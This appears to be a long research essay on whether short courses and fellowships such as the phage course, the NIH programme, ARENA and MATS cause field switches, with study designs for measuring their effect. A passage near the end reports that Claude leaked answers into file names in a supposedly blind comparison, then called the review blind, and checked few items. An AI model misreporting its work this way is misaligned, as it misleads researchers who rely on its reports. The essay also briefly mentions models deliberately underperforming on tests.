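Much of the tacit know-how in these cases could be written down or built into equipment. Collins himself describes how difficult procedures become routine as scientists learn which details matter and write them down, or package the whole experiment so that the user needs little skill. Firms were soon selling TEA lasers, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology* (Lynch, 2002) describes protocols as one of the field's main organisational resources. The cloning manual from Cold Spring Harbor reached thousands of biologists who never took the course.

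A video could show more than a manual, such as the frame around the laser's capacitor or the change in the light when a needle touches agar. But it can't show viewers what went wrong in their own dishes. Even good instructions leave people with questions. By 1974, an unusually detailed article on the TEA laser gave scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check that the measurements were correct.

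People may also gain confidence from an expert. A physicist told Collins that helium-neon lasers take so much patience to start that nobody would believe they worked unless they already knew it. "Once you know it will go you can do it," he said. Maurice Wilkes missed most of the Moore School lectures but still went home more confident about what he could build. ARENA's participants thought they would have needed about twice as long alone, and one attributed the benefit to structure and motivation.

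If confidence is what matters, scientists could give readers some of it in their papers. Collins suggests that they report how many attempts an experiment took at first and how many it takes now. Someone who knows that the first success took 165 attempts is less likely to give up after ten.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Suppose that people who want to learn a method all receive the same protocol, materials and amount of time, and that the organisers assign them at random to one of these conditions:

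| Condition | Expert available | Timetable, partners and honest advice about difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | No | No |
| Study group | No | Yes |
| Course | Yes | Yes |

If courses mainly supply confidence and discipline, the study group should do nearly as well as the course. If they mainly pass on tacit knowledge, the study group should do little better than the people working alone. The method should have a clear test of success, as building a laser does, so that nobody has to rely on students' own ratings. If most failures happen at the same step, the organisers can add a sentence about that step to the protocol and try again. An improvement would show that the missing knowledge was relational.

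In Collins's work, the people most like a study group learned from someone who had all the details but no working laser. They failed, which favours tacit knowledge as the explanation, though there were only two such reports. Lack of discipline is also a poor explanation for failure among professional physicists who spent months on a machine, though it is more plausible for someone working through coding exercises at home in the evenings.

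### Machine learning and research taste

Machine-learning researchers have an advantage over the laser builders because they can copy code exactly. One British group built what looked like a perfect copy of a working TEA laser, but could not get it to run and gave up. Someone who copies a program and its data, and runs it with the same software and settings, will usually get much the same result. With shared code, researchers need to collect much less relational know-how in person.

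A paper is less help when a newcomer has to choose an experiment or make sense of an odd result. Suppose a student thinks one part of a language model does arithmetic. The student switches it off, and the model's score on a set of sums falls from 80% to 50%. This result may mean very little, even if the code ran perfectly. If switching off other parts of the same size lowers the score to about 52%, the student has learned only that damage makes the model worse. If the model also gets worse at grammar, the part may not be specific to arithmetic.

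A manual can include instructions for running a comparison like this, but it is much harder to write down which of many possible comparisons matters for a new result, or how to tell whether a strange number is a bug or a discovery. Researchers often call this judgement *research taste*. Neel Nanda, who mentored Joseph Bloom at MATS, wrote in a 2025 post, *My Research Process: Understanding and Cultivating Research Taste*, that a researcher can find out quickly whether a small decision was right, but may need months to learn whether a problem was worth choosing. A mentor can give feedback on that choice before the student has spent those months.

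In Collins's terms, taste is partly relational tacit knowledge, since mentors can explain some of their reasons when a student asks. It is also partly collective, because a good choice depends on what other researchers already know and would find convincing. A five-week course of set exercises gives students little practice at making such choices.

Taste may also include some superstition, like the rule about the laboratory lights. A student can learn to share a mentor's preferences without getting any better at research. To check for this, organisers could ask mentors and newcomers to predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them. If the mentors predict no better than the newcomers, much of what they call taste may be habit or fashion. If they predict better, the organisers could test the newcomers again after three months with a mentor and compare them with similar people who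 spent the time working alone.

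## Did the courses cause the field switches?

At least 30 of the first 130 or so people who took the phage course became phage workers or bacterial geneticists. Some of them would have done so without it, and to judge the course we need to know roughly how many.

Suppose that *A* is the share of a course's students who end up in the new field, and *N* is the share in some comparison group. *A*₀ is the share of the same students who would have ended up there if they had never taken the course. Then

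*A* − *N* = (*A* − *A*₀) + (*A*₀ − *N*)

The left side is the observable gap. The first bracket is the training effect on the students, and the second is the selection effect, the gap that would exist without the course. Suppose 40% of students enter the field, compared with 10% of other scientists, a gap of 30 percentage points. If 25% of the students would have entered it without the course, the course accounts for 15 of those points and selection for the other 15.

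A good comparison group makes the selection effect small. Applicants who narrowly missed a place are a much better choice than scientists in general, most of whom never wanted to enter the field.

### What the phage course might have added

The phage course has no comparison group, so the best we can do is try different values of *A*₀. If a share *p* of the 130 students would have become phage workers or bacterial geneticists anyway, the course added 30 − 130*p* people:

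| Share who would have done so anyway | Number of people | Added by the course |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5 | about 23 |
| 10% | 13 | 17 |
| 15% | 19.5 | about 10 |
| 23% | 30 | none |

These values of *p* are all believable, but the course's estimated effect ranges from large to zero depending on which one is right. If *p* were 30%, the effect would be negative, because 39 people would have entered the field without the course and only 30 did with it. A negative effect is also possible, since three weeks of counting plaques could put people off.

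The share also averages over very different students. Giuseppe Bertani already worked in genetics at Cold Spring Harbor when he enrolled, while Gordon Lark was an eighteen-year-old looking for a summer job. Suppose that 30 of the 130 students were as committed as Bertani, and that 60% of them would have entered the field without the course, along with 5% of the other 100. That is 18 + 5, or 23 people, so the course would account for only seven of those who entered. A fairly small group of committed students can therefore account for most of a course's apparent success.

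Not everyone who took up phage research because of the course changed fields. A bacteriologist who started working on phages made a much smaller change than Benzer, who had trained as a physicist.

A historian could narrow the range by checking what each student had published before the course. It would also help to find the names of the people who wanted to do the experiments in 1951, when the laboratory did not have room for everyone.

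### Boot camps for doctoral students

The most discouraging evidence about short courses comes from American doctoral students in the life sciences. Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, followed 294 students at 53 institutions for two years. Forty-eight had attended a boot camp (typically two days to two weeks) or a "bridge" programme (four to eight weeks) just before or just after the first year of their doctorate.

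Besides students' own views of what they had learned, the study used research proposals or reports that they handed in before they started and at the end of each year. Two biologists marked each one without knowing who had written it. The researchers also counted publications and asked students how much they felt part of the research community.

The researchers made 115 comparisons between students who had attended and students who had not, and found no reliable difference. Two or four comparisons, depending on what else the researchers controlled for, passed the usual test of statistical significance, all in favour of students who had not attended. Chance alone would produce about six.

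Students in earlier studies had praised such courses, but Feldon and colleagues think students confuse a course's intensity with its effectiveness. People generally learn more when teaching is spread over a longer period, but they tend to feel they learn more from concentrated blocks. This is another reason to be careful with the self-ratings that ARENA collects on the last day.

In *When Do Workshops Work?*, Word (2017) replied on behalf of Software Carpentry and Data Carpentry, which run two-day computing workshops for researchers. She agreed that longer courses are better when people can take them, but objected that the study had combined programmes with different aims and included only 48 attendees.

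The numbers support her. A comparison of 48 people with 246 will reliably detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above two-thirds of the others. But only 26 of the 48 said their course had covered data analysis. If it improved their skills by 0.4 standard deviations and did nothing for the other 22, the average gain would be

0.4 × 26 ÷ 48 = 0.22 standard deviations

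The study was probably too small to detect a gain of that size. But its few notable differences all went against the courses, so its results don't suggest that a larger sample would have shown a benefit.

Word's other main objection is that the students who skipped the boot camp could catch up, because their doctorates probably taught them many of the same things. This objection matters more for people changing fields. Purdue's physics department, for example, would not have taught Benzer to count plaques.

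Her own evidence is weaker than that of the study she criticised. In a survey of 530 people who had taken Carpentries workshops, 77% said they were more confident with the tools they had learned. But the survey had no comparison group and relied on respondents' assessments of themselves.

*Workshop Benefits* (2018) reports another reply, from Rochelle Tractenberg, who pointed out that short workshops teach skills near the bottom of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale that runs from remembering facts to evaluating ideas. The biologists who marked the students' work assessed skills closer to the top, such as designing experiments and drawing conclusions that follow from the data. A test of the technique a course had taught might have given a different result.

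The students in this study had already chosen the life sciences, so the study cannot show whether a course makes people change fields. It does weaken the claim that a few weeks of general training will make someone a better researcher. The phage course had a narrower goal, which was to teach a small set of measurements to people who could not yet make them.

### Doctors who went to the NIH

The Associate Training Program at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) provides stronger evidence that training can redirect a career. It brought young doctors to the NIH campus in Maryland to do research for two or three years. Taking part also counted as military service, which made the programme very popular during the Vietnam War.

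*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) traced the careers of 3,075 men who applied between 1965 and 1975 and reached the interview stage. Of these, 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. The study became possible in 2015, when an NIH archivist found the index cards of unsuccessful candidates, which people had thought were destroyed, at the National Archives.

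People who apply for training often already want the career it leads to, which makes it hard for studies to isolate the training's effect. The war reduces this problem because many of these doctors mainly wanted to avoid the draft. Anthony Fauci, who later directed the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, said he went "because I didn't have any choice".

Of the attendees, 69% took a research-focused job at the end of their training, compared with 46% of non-attendees. Some of this gap came from differences that existed before the programme, because the NIH preferred applicants who had published papers or gone to leading medical schools. Azoulay and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to attendees and non-attendees whose backgrounds were unusual for their group.

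Suppose 100 applicants have similar records and each has an 80% chance of getting in. About 80 attend, and each gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. The other 20 each get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. Each group then counts as 100 people. Repeating this for every kind of record produces two groups with about the same mix of publications, degrees and medical schools.

After a correction of this kind, the gap in research jobs was about 17 points. In terms of the earlier formula,

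23 = 17 + 6

so the training accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap and selection for the rest. Selection mattered more for some other outcomes. Those who attended published about twice as many papers over their careers as those who did not, or 109% more, and the correction reduced this to 64%.

The correction accounts only for what was recorded. An interviewer might have recognised research talent that the index cards don't show, and the 17 points would then be too high. But interviewers had little evidence of research ability, since most applicants had published nothing. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got his place largely because he had studied literature. His interviewer's wife, a poet, had complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. The effect on publications was also at least as large among the 1,837 applicants who had no papers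 when they applied.

The NIH programme is the closest of these cases to a field switch, because it moved people from treating patients to doing research. It also affected what kind of research they did. About 20% of attendees' papers were in laboratory science, compared with 11% for other applicants who continued to publish. This difference is hard to explain by selection alone, because interviewers would have had to predict each doctor's style of research as well as his ability.

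However, even the shortest normal stay at the NIH was about 35 times as long as the phage course. A MATS fellowship with the longest extension is closer to the NIH stay. The doctors who missed out had other training, and those who attended spent only about six months longer in training overall. The study therefore compares the NIH with ordinary medical and research training, and the effect compared with no further training could be different.

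### Summer programmes that allocated places at random

If organisers choose students by lottery, those who get a place and those who do not should be alike on average. The selection effect is then close to zero, and the observed gap is a fair estimate of the effect of offering someone a place.

Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, ran an experiment of this kind with American school students. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation* gives the sample as 2,084. A technical university allocated places on three programmes in the summers of 2014 to 2016, partly at random and partly according to application scores:

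| Offer | Earned a STEM degree within six years |
|---|---|
| No place | 52% |
| Six weeks on campus | 64% |
| One week on campus | 64% |
| Six months online, with a short visit | 55% |

The difference between the online programme and no place was small enough to be due to chance.

The two campus programmes had the same effect, though students can hardly have learned as much science in one week as in six. Cohodes and colleagues think the programmes had this effect mainly because participants found out more about applying to college and aimed higher. Students who won places were more likely to go to highly selective colleges, where more students finish their degrees. There was also some sign that the university counted a place on its six-week programme in an applicant's favour.

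These teenagers already liked science, so they are very different from a physicist with a doctorate who wants to study viruses. But the experiment shows that one week can affect what people are doing six years later, even if they learn little science in it. A scientist who hears about a job over lunch at LISA, or gets a reference from a MATS mentor, may benefit in a similar way.

### Comparing people on either side of a line

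Few organisers will choose their students by lottery. If they rank applicants and accept everyone above a cutoff, researchers can use *regression discontinuity*, which compares applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. The last applicant accepted is probably very similar to the first one rejected, so a sudden jump in later success at the cutoff is likely to be an effect of the programme.

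Suppose that an applicant's chance of staying in research rises by one point with each place in the ranking. The weakest successful applicant, at rank 0, has a 60% chance, and the strongest, at rank 10, has 70%. The best unsuccessful applicant, at rank −1, has 59%, and the weakest, at rank −10, has 50%. On average the successful applicants do 10.5 points better, but the chance rises by only the usual one point between ranks −1 and 0, so the programme made no difference. If the applicant at rank −1 had a 49% chance instead, the 11-point gap would suggest an effect of about ten points.

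Non, van Honk and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Getting off to a flying start?* to study the Rubicon grant, which pays for researchers in the Netherlands to work abroad for up to two years after their doctorate. They had data on 2,292 applicants from 2005 to 2013, of whom 697 won a grant. The applicants competed in 75 separate contests, each with its own budget. To combine the contests, Non and colleagues gave the weakest winner in each a rank of 0 and the best loser −1.

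One study found that being accepted had no significant effect on how much applicants published in the next five years, how often others cited their papers, how many new co-authors they had, or whether they stopped publishing. It suggests that unsuccessful applicants found other ways to start an academic career. A similar study of a Swiss grant did find benefits, but its applicants were further into their careers and could go abroad for longer.

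The Rubicon grant differs from a course in a new field, because its winners already had a doctorate in their subject and mostly needed money and a host. It is still a useful warning that a programme can have excellent graduates and very little effect, because strong applicants who miss one opportunity will often find another.

Regression discontinuity also requires organisers to follow the cutoff. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, studied NIH fellowships for researchers who had recently finished a doctorate. Expert reviewers scored the applications, but NIH staff could pass over an applicant for one with a worse score. The institutes could also move money between rounds, which shifted the cutoff. People on either side of it might therefore differ in qualities that staff had noticed when choosing between them. Ginther and Heggeness concluded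 that the method does not suit awards of this kind.

MATS used a score to decide which applicants reached the last stage in 2026, but comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff would reveal very little about the fellowship's effect. MATS found that mentors ranked almost none of the people who had only just reached that stage, so nearly all applicants on both sides of the cutoff missed out. Selection for the fellowship depends on the later step in which each mentor or team ranks its own candidates.

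### A waiting-list study for MATS

The best available comparison for MATS is probably between the people it accepts and the people on its waiting list. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 126 offers and 63 people on the waiting list for summer 2026. At least one mentor or team had ranked each person in both groups, so the two groups should be much more alike than fellows and ordinary applicants are.

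MATS should record each person's field, recent research and job offers on the day it makes its admissions decisions. Otherwise it could credit the fellowship with jobs people had already been offered. Some ARENA participants, for example, had offers before their course began, and an observer might have credited the course with those jobs. After two or three years, researchers who do not know who attended would look up each person's main work and decide whether it was in AI safety.

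Follow-up studies should use public records wherever possible, because some people won't answer a survey. Suppose that 13 of the 63 people on the waiting list don't respond, and 30 of the other 50 work in AI safety. The reported figure would be 60%, but the true one could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. Azoulay and colleagues also could not trace 13 people, but that was out of more than 3,000.

The main difficulty is the number of people. Suppose that 120 fellows take up their places, and that about 60% of each group would work in AI safety if the fellowship had no effect. Chance alone would make the gap between the groups vary, with a standard error of

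√(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/120 + 1/63)) = 0.076

or 7.6 percentage points. A study normally needs a true gap of 2.8 standard errors to be reliable. Of this, 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and another 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The smallest gap that one cohort could reliably detect is therefore

2.8 × 7.6 = 21 points

Three cohorts of the same size would include 360 fellows and 189 people from the waiting lists. The standard error would fall to 4.4 points, and the smallest gap that could be reliably detected would fall to about 12 points.

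MATS has reported that 75% to 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. If the true figures were 75% for fellows and 60% for people on the waiting list, a study of one cohort would have about an even chance of detecting the difference. Three cohorts would very probably be enough. To detect a gap of five percentage points, MATS would need about 18 cohorts, and the programme would have changed a great deal by then.

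Field switches are harder to study because some fellows already work in AI safety when they apply. If half of each group came from other fields, a study could reliably detect a gap between the groups among those people only if it were at least about 30 points with one cohort, or 17 with three.

The fellows would also start with an advantage, because mentors preferred them. Researchers could correct for application scores and mentors' rankings, as Azoulay and colleagues did for publications and medical schools, but not for an impression that a mentor never wrote down. MATS could avoid the problem by asking each mentor to name two applicants they would be equally happy to take for their last place, and tossing a coin to choose between them. With 63 such pairs per cohort, a study could detect a gap of about 24 points with one cohort and about 14 with three. The coin toss would make the study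 slightly less sensitive, but any gap it found would be much easier to believe.

### Applicants who go elsewhere

Some people on the waiting list will apply again over the next three years. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of new applicants. Some of the comparison group will therefore become MATS fellows later, which makes the gap between the groups smaller.

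If MATS had used a coin toss, researchers could correct for this. Suppose that 95% of the people who win the toss attend, and 25% of those who lose it attend a later cohort. If the winners are 12 points more likely to end up in AI safety, the effect of attending would be about

12 ÷ (0.95 − 0.25) = 17 points

This calculation assumes that winning the toss affects people's careers only by making them more likely to attend. It applies only to people whose attendance depended on the toss.

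Other people on the waiting list will go to ARENA, PIBBSS or another programme. The study would measure how much better MATS is than the alternatives, which is what an applicant with several offers needs to know. A donor deciding whether to pay for any of these programmes needs to know what would happen if none of them existed. If every programme turned physicists into AI safety researchers equally well, and everyone who missed one got into another, a study of any single programme would find no effect, even though closing them all might leave the field with far fewer people.

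It is better to keep everyone in the comparison, including those who found a place in another programme, and report how many did. People who entered no programme may have lost interest, so comparing fellows only with them would bring back the selection effect.

### Effects on the whole field

Even a perfect comparison of individuals can mislead about whether a program adds researchers to a field. Suppose there are 30 jobs in AI safety and 60 equally good candidates, half of whom become fellows. Without the fellowship, 15 people from each half would get jobs. With it, employers prefer fellows and hire 24 of them and six of the others. The fellows' success rate is 60 percentage points higher (80% versus 20%), but the field has the same number of researchers as it would have had without the fellowship, though some of them may be better at their jobs because of it.

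Comparing individuals can also make a programme look less useful than it is. Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS with the existence of Apollo Research. If Apollo hires someone from the MATS waiting list, that person counts as a success for the comparison group and reduces the measured effect. A study of the gene-cloning course would have the same problem, given what Gert-Jan van Ommen reported about it.

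Some of the benefit may appear only in the next generation. Azoulay and colleagues counted junior researchers who had trained with the NIH applicants and later won a major NIH grant themselves. A three-year study would have missed nearly all of them. Before any correction for selection, doctors who had attended the programme averaged 0.76 such trainees each, compared with 0.21 for those who had not.

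Researchers could look for these wider effects by comparing whole fields, some with a summer course and some without. But few fields are suitable, and organisers tend to start courses in subjects that are already growing, as yeast genetics was in the 1970s. For AI safety, it would be more practical to ask employers what they would have done if they had not hired a particular fellow. The fellowship probably added a researcher if the employer would have left the post empty, but probably added little through that job if the employer would have hired someone equally good from the same pool of newcomers.

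## How the courses compare, and which design lessons carry over to alignment

For most of these courses, nobody has counted how many scientists changed fields as a result, so anyone who wants to copy one has to judge which parts of its design mattered. In the table below, Les Houches also represents Varenna and Cargèse, which had a similar design. Cells are empty where figures are missing.

| Course | Length | Class size | Applicants admitted | Time spent doing | Standard material | What students took home | Where they could work next |
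|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage, 1945–1951 | 3 weeks | 6–16 | | About half | Seven phages, one host strain | Plaque counting, a manual from 1950 | Their own laboratory |
| Yeast genetics, 2010s | 3 weeks | About 16 | | | Shared strains | Tetrad dissection, gene replacement | Their own laboratory |
| Gene cloning, 1980 | 3 weeks | 16 | 9% | All day, apart from 21 lectures | | Cloning methods, a manual from 1982 | Their own laboratory |
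| Synthetic biology, since 2013 | 2 weeks | 16 | | | | Current methods, sometimes a paper | Biotechnology firms, universities |
| Physiology, 2004–2012 | 7 weeks | About 28 | | About 80% on projects | | Questions to pursue | Universities |
| Neurobiology, 2016 | 8 weeks | Up to 14 | | Nearly all | | Recording and imaging methods | Laboratories with the equipment |
| Computational neuroscience, 1988 | 4 weeks | 23 | 62% | | Modelling software | A model of nerve cells | Universities |
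| Moore School, 1946 | 8 weeks | 28 | By invitation | Almost none | None | Notes, contacts | Employers who wanted computers |
| Les Houches, 1951 | 8 weeks | About 25 | About 12% | Little | None | Lecture notes, contacts | Universities, Saclay |
| Santa Fe, 2019 | 4 weeks | 81 | | | None | A joint paper, contacts | Their own department |
| Telluride, 2003 | 3 weeks | 26, plus invited researchers | 38% | Afternoons and evenings | A common signal format for chips | Contacts | Their own department, companies |
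| ARENA, summer 2026 | 5 weeks | 26 | 6% | Most of each day | GPT-2, Inspect | Code, online exercises | Safety organisations |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks, often 6–12 months more | About 120 | 6% | Nearly all | None | A project, a mentor's reference | Safety organisations, AI companies |
| PIBBSS, 2022–2024 | About 3 months | 12–20 | | Nearly all | None | A project, contacts | Universities, safety organisations |

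The admission figures reflect how many people wanted a place and are a poor guide to teaching quality. The computational neuroscience course, for example, admitted 62% of applicants in its first year and was still running more than 30 years later.

### Features the successful courses shared

Active researchers taught nearly all of these courses. They knew which mistakes ruin an experiment, and they could offer a promising student a job. The cloning manual comes closest to being an exception, because it reached thousands of biologists without a teacher.

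Phage workers and yeast geneticists used standard material, so they could compare their results with other people's as soon as they got home from their courses. But the Physiology course did well even though it gave each team a different question.

Students at Les Houches lived together. ARENA first housed its participants in one building in January 2026, and they liked having somewhere to get to know each other away from work. Earlier groups had stayed in separate rented properties around the office, but one of them, the spring 2025 group, reported slightly larger gains in reinforcement learning than the January group. In summer 2026, participants had a 40-minute journey to the office, and several thought a closer building would have brought the group together more.

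Running a course every year lets teachers fix what went wrong. The Moore School ran its lectures only once, but they still changed the navy codebreakers' plans. Most long-running courses produced a manual or code that students could use afterwards, but the Neurobiology course had no written exercises in 2016, more than 40 years after it began.

The phage meetings kept former students in touch with the field. Students from the gene-cloning course needed such meetings less, because they went back to very different subjects and soon had a manual to consult.

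None of these features was essential, and some served the same purpose. For example, a former student whose experiment had failed could get help from a manual or by telephoning Fred Sherman. An organiser can work out what students will lack when they get home, then choose the cheapest feature that provides it.

### Lectures, exercises and projects

Lectures suited the engineers at the Moore School and the theorists at Les Houches, but a physicist entering alignment usually needs hands-on practice, as Benzer did.

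Set exercises suit teaching a method whose usual mistakes are known, and projects give students practice in choosing a question. Several courses do both, in very different proportions. The Physiology course spent six of its 42 working days (14%) on a boot camp and nearly all the rest on projects. ARENA spends four of its five weeks (80%) on exercises. In summer 2026 it added a hackathon, a short project, and participants valued the extra practice. Six of the 26 participants thought the course was too short, and several wanted longer projects. Adding a week of projects would raise their share from 20% to 33%.

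It also matters whether students have already committed to the field, as Giuseppe Bertani had and Gordon Lark had not. Even at ARENA, which selects for commitment, 18 of the 26 said the course had changed their career goals at least partly, and four called the change significant. So a course can still influence which job a committed person looks for.

### The 2023 recommendations on short courses

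*An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* (Williams, Tractenberg and colleagues, 2023) makes 14 recommendations for workshops, boot camps and short courses in the life sciences and beyond. Thirty experts from ten countries agreed on them after a three-day meeting at a Cold Spring Harbor conference centre. They called their framework the Bicycle Principles because it has two cycles. One covers the teaching, which should be based on good evidence, be effective, include everyone, and enable students to keep learning on their own. The other covers how a course can reach more people and keep running.

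The most useful recommendation for alignment is *catalytic learning*, which means teaching students to direct their own learning after the course ends. A five-week course cannot cover a whole field, so its last week should include a plan for what each student will learn next and who will help them.

The group also recommends diagnostic assessment, which means testing what students can do so that teachers can adjust. Some participants did not finish ARENA's interpretability week. A short test beforehand could show who needs more preparation, as the phage course's mathematics test did in 1945.

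Williams and colleagues warn that some learners benefit even from a badly taught course, which applies especially to programmes as selective as ARENA and MATS. Williams and colleagues also think that retraining in a new discipline may take more than a short course. Their recommendations are expert opinion. Many of the experts run short courses themselves, which makes them more credible when they acknowledge the limits of such courses.

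### How alignment differs from the older fields

Every phage worker counted plaques, and a student who learned this in 1945 could still use the skill in 1970. Alignment researchers agree much less about what a beginner must know. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team moved away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering neural networks and now prefers methods it can test on smaller tasks related to real safety problems. One participant in ARENA's summer course asked whether it should spend less time on interpretability, although more people chose the interpretability week as their favourite than any other.

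Alignment material also goes out of date faster. Seven years passed between the first and second editions of the cloning manual, whereas ARENA writes that leading techniques can become obsolete "within a matter of months". After its January 2026 course, ARENA made the largest expansion of its curriculum to date, including five sets of exercises on alignment science, each meant to take a day or two, and material on AI control (preventing harm from a system that may be working against its users). It also hoped to hire someone full-time to keep the course current.

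However, the basics have lasted longer than the research topics. Participants in 2026 still built GPT-2, a model from 2019, because newer language models use the same main components. A course can keep the same core and replace the rest each year, as the synthetic biology course does.

Another difference is that most phage students could use the method back at their own university, while many people who move into alignment need a new employer. Some can do alignment research from an existing post, as the law professor Gabriel Weil did.

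MATS Research, the organisation behind MATS, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said their main constraint was a shortage of senior people who could supervise newcomers. Organisations therefore wanted people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on references from researchers they trusted. This makes a fellowship valuable as a long job interview, although some employers thought three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently. MATS has an interest in finding that fellowships are valuable, but the shortage of supervisors is also a reason to doubt that more fellowships alone would produce many more researchers. If 100 senior people can each supervise two newcomers for two years, they have room for only 100 new people a year, however many the courses train.

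### What beginners should practise when agents write the code

Coding agents, which write and run programs from instructions in ordinary language, can now do much of what ARENA's exercises teach. A beginner who asks an agent to build GPT-2 may get a working program in minutes and learn very little.

Some people who train newcomers favour using agents for research. In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, recommends that students use them for all the code in a 30-hour project, so that they can spend their time choosing experiments and thinking about surprising results. It advises students to check the code by asking the model to summarise it and questioning the model until they are confident.

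That check may not be enough. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a fellow who attended from January to March 2026 describes using Anthropic's model Claude for all coding. Claude wrote working code quickly but made scientific mistakes. When asked to set up a blind comparison of two sets of examples, it often included the behaviour being studied in the file name, which gave the reviewer the answer. It then reported that the review had been blind. The fellow could supervise two experiments at once, but when they tried four, all four had critical logical flaws.

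Claude also tended to check fewer than 10% of the items in a long list. Suppose a set of 150 responses contains 15 bad ones, and the agent reads 15 at random. The chance that it finds no bad ones is

(135/150) × (134/149) × … × (121/136) = 0.19

or nearly one in five. If it reads 45, the chance falls below 1%. A student who can do this calculation knows when to distrust the words "the dataset looks good". Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but someone still has to notice the ones that remain.

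Employers told MATS Research that senior engineers get much more from AI agents than juniors do, because senior engineers recognise bad designs that juniors often accept. They expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with judgement and research taste. They still valued the kind of training that machine-learning boot camps provide. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, also found that people who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction.

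People may need to practise a skill before they can supervise AI agents that use it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. They randomly assigned half to use an AI assistant, and gave everyone up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on debugging, the skill a supervisor of agents needs most. The assistant did not save significant time either.

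How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. In the three where people kept thinking about the problem, for example by asking for explanations, average scores ranged from 65% to 86%, compared with 24% to 39% in the other three. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions, and each group had only a few people.

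Other studies differ on the overall effect. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of students learning to program and found no significant effect on exam results. Some of those exams allowed AI, so they did not all measure what students could do alone. In one trial of 211 people, described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without it. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

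A September 2026 experiment with 55 students, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, shows why finished work is a poor measure of learning. Students with AI scored 89% on the programming tasks, while those without it scored 69%, but the AI group did worse on a quiz about what they remembered. Right after the session, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of the others.

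These results suggest that alignment courses should keep some exercises without AI, mainly for ideas students will need when checking an agent's work. A participant could write attention by hand once, then let an agent write the rest of the model and spend the saved time finding faults. Teachers could give students ten agent-written experiments, some with a missing mask, an unfair comparison or a revealing file name, and ask which results they would trust. ARENA's participants are interested in this sort of training, as agentic coding was among the additions they requested most often.

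A short test without AI would also be a better measure than self-ratings. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site and compared their records with their entry to contests that ban AI. The contests appeared to admit people who used AI to support their practice and exclude those who used it to replace practice. The study was observational, but its results fit the idea that two people can hand in equally good AI-assisted work and have very different skills.

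### A fixed set of shared models and tasks

Courses could agree to use the same few models and tasks, as phage researchers agreed to work on the same seven viruses. Students in London and Cape Town could then compare results, and organisers could give each year's class the same test. Open models would suit this because anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using the same version, while companies can change or withdraw their own models.

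Some of this material exists, including GPT-2 and Inspect. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* released code that one mentor's MATS fellows share, with examples of how to use it.

But the phage treaty probably drew attention away from dormant viruses. People who work only on small models may likewise miss behaviour found mainly in more capable models, such as deliberately doing badly on a test. A fixed set of public tasks would also lose its value if developers trained new models on the answers.

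The proposal is therefore good for teaching and for comparing methods, but too narrow for a whole research programme. Courses could use a small model and a much larger one, and replace three of ten tasks each year. The other seven would still allow a comparison with the previous class. Every student should also do one project outside the set.

### A yearly working meeting for graduates

The first phage meeting had only eight people, so a meeting for course graduates could start small. Its main value would be in sharing unfinished work. Talking to other fellows over dinner kept the MATS fellow from pursuing two ideas that people elsewhere were already working on. Someone who had gone home to a physics department might have spent months on them.

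People who already work at LISA or in Berkeley have such conversations all year, so another conference would add little for them. The same fellow went to several outside events and found that none led to anything significant. A meeting would help most if it gave priority to people in universities, satellite courses and places with few other alignment researchers. Each participant could present a result they did not understand and spend an afternoon working on it with others.

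A reunion would be fairly cheap, and organisers could use the registration form to ask graduates what they now work on. They would still have to trace the graduates who didn't come, since people who have left the field are the least likely to attend.

### Places for established scientists

Established scientists who move into alignment could help with its shortage of supervisors. A professor already knows how to run a research group and may be able to take doctoral students without changing employers. The phage course admitted established scientists from the start.

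MATS's scoring formula makes it harder for scientists from other fields to get into its empirical track, because it gives lower scores for research experience in distant fields. It would help to reserve a few places for these applicants and have a separate panel judge them on the quality of their past work. But a professor can be as confused as any other beginner about which alignment problems matter, and would need a mentor before supervising others.

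The Simons Foundation's Pivot Fellowship, a longer alternative to a summer course, places established scientists with a mentor in another field. Eight fellows spoke at its annual meeting in April 2026, including Alan Dorsey, a physicist who had moved from the theory of materials to climate science. He could reuse much of his mathematics because some waves near the equator behave like electrons at the edge of certain materials.

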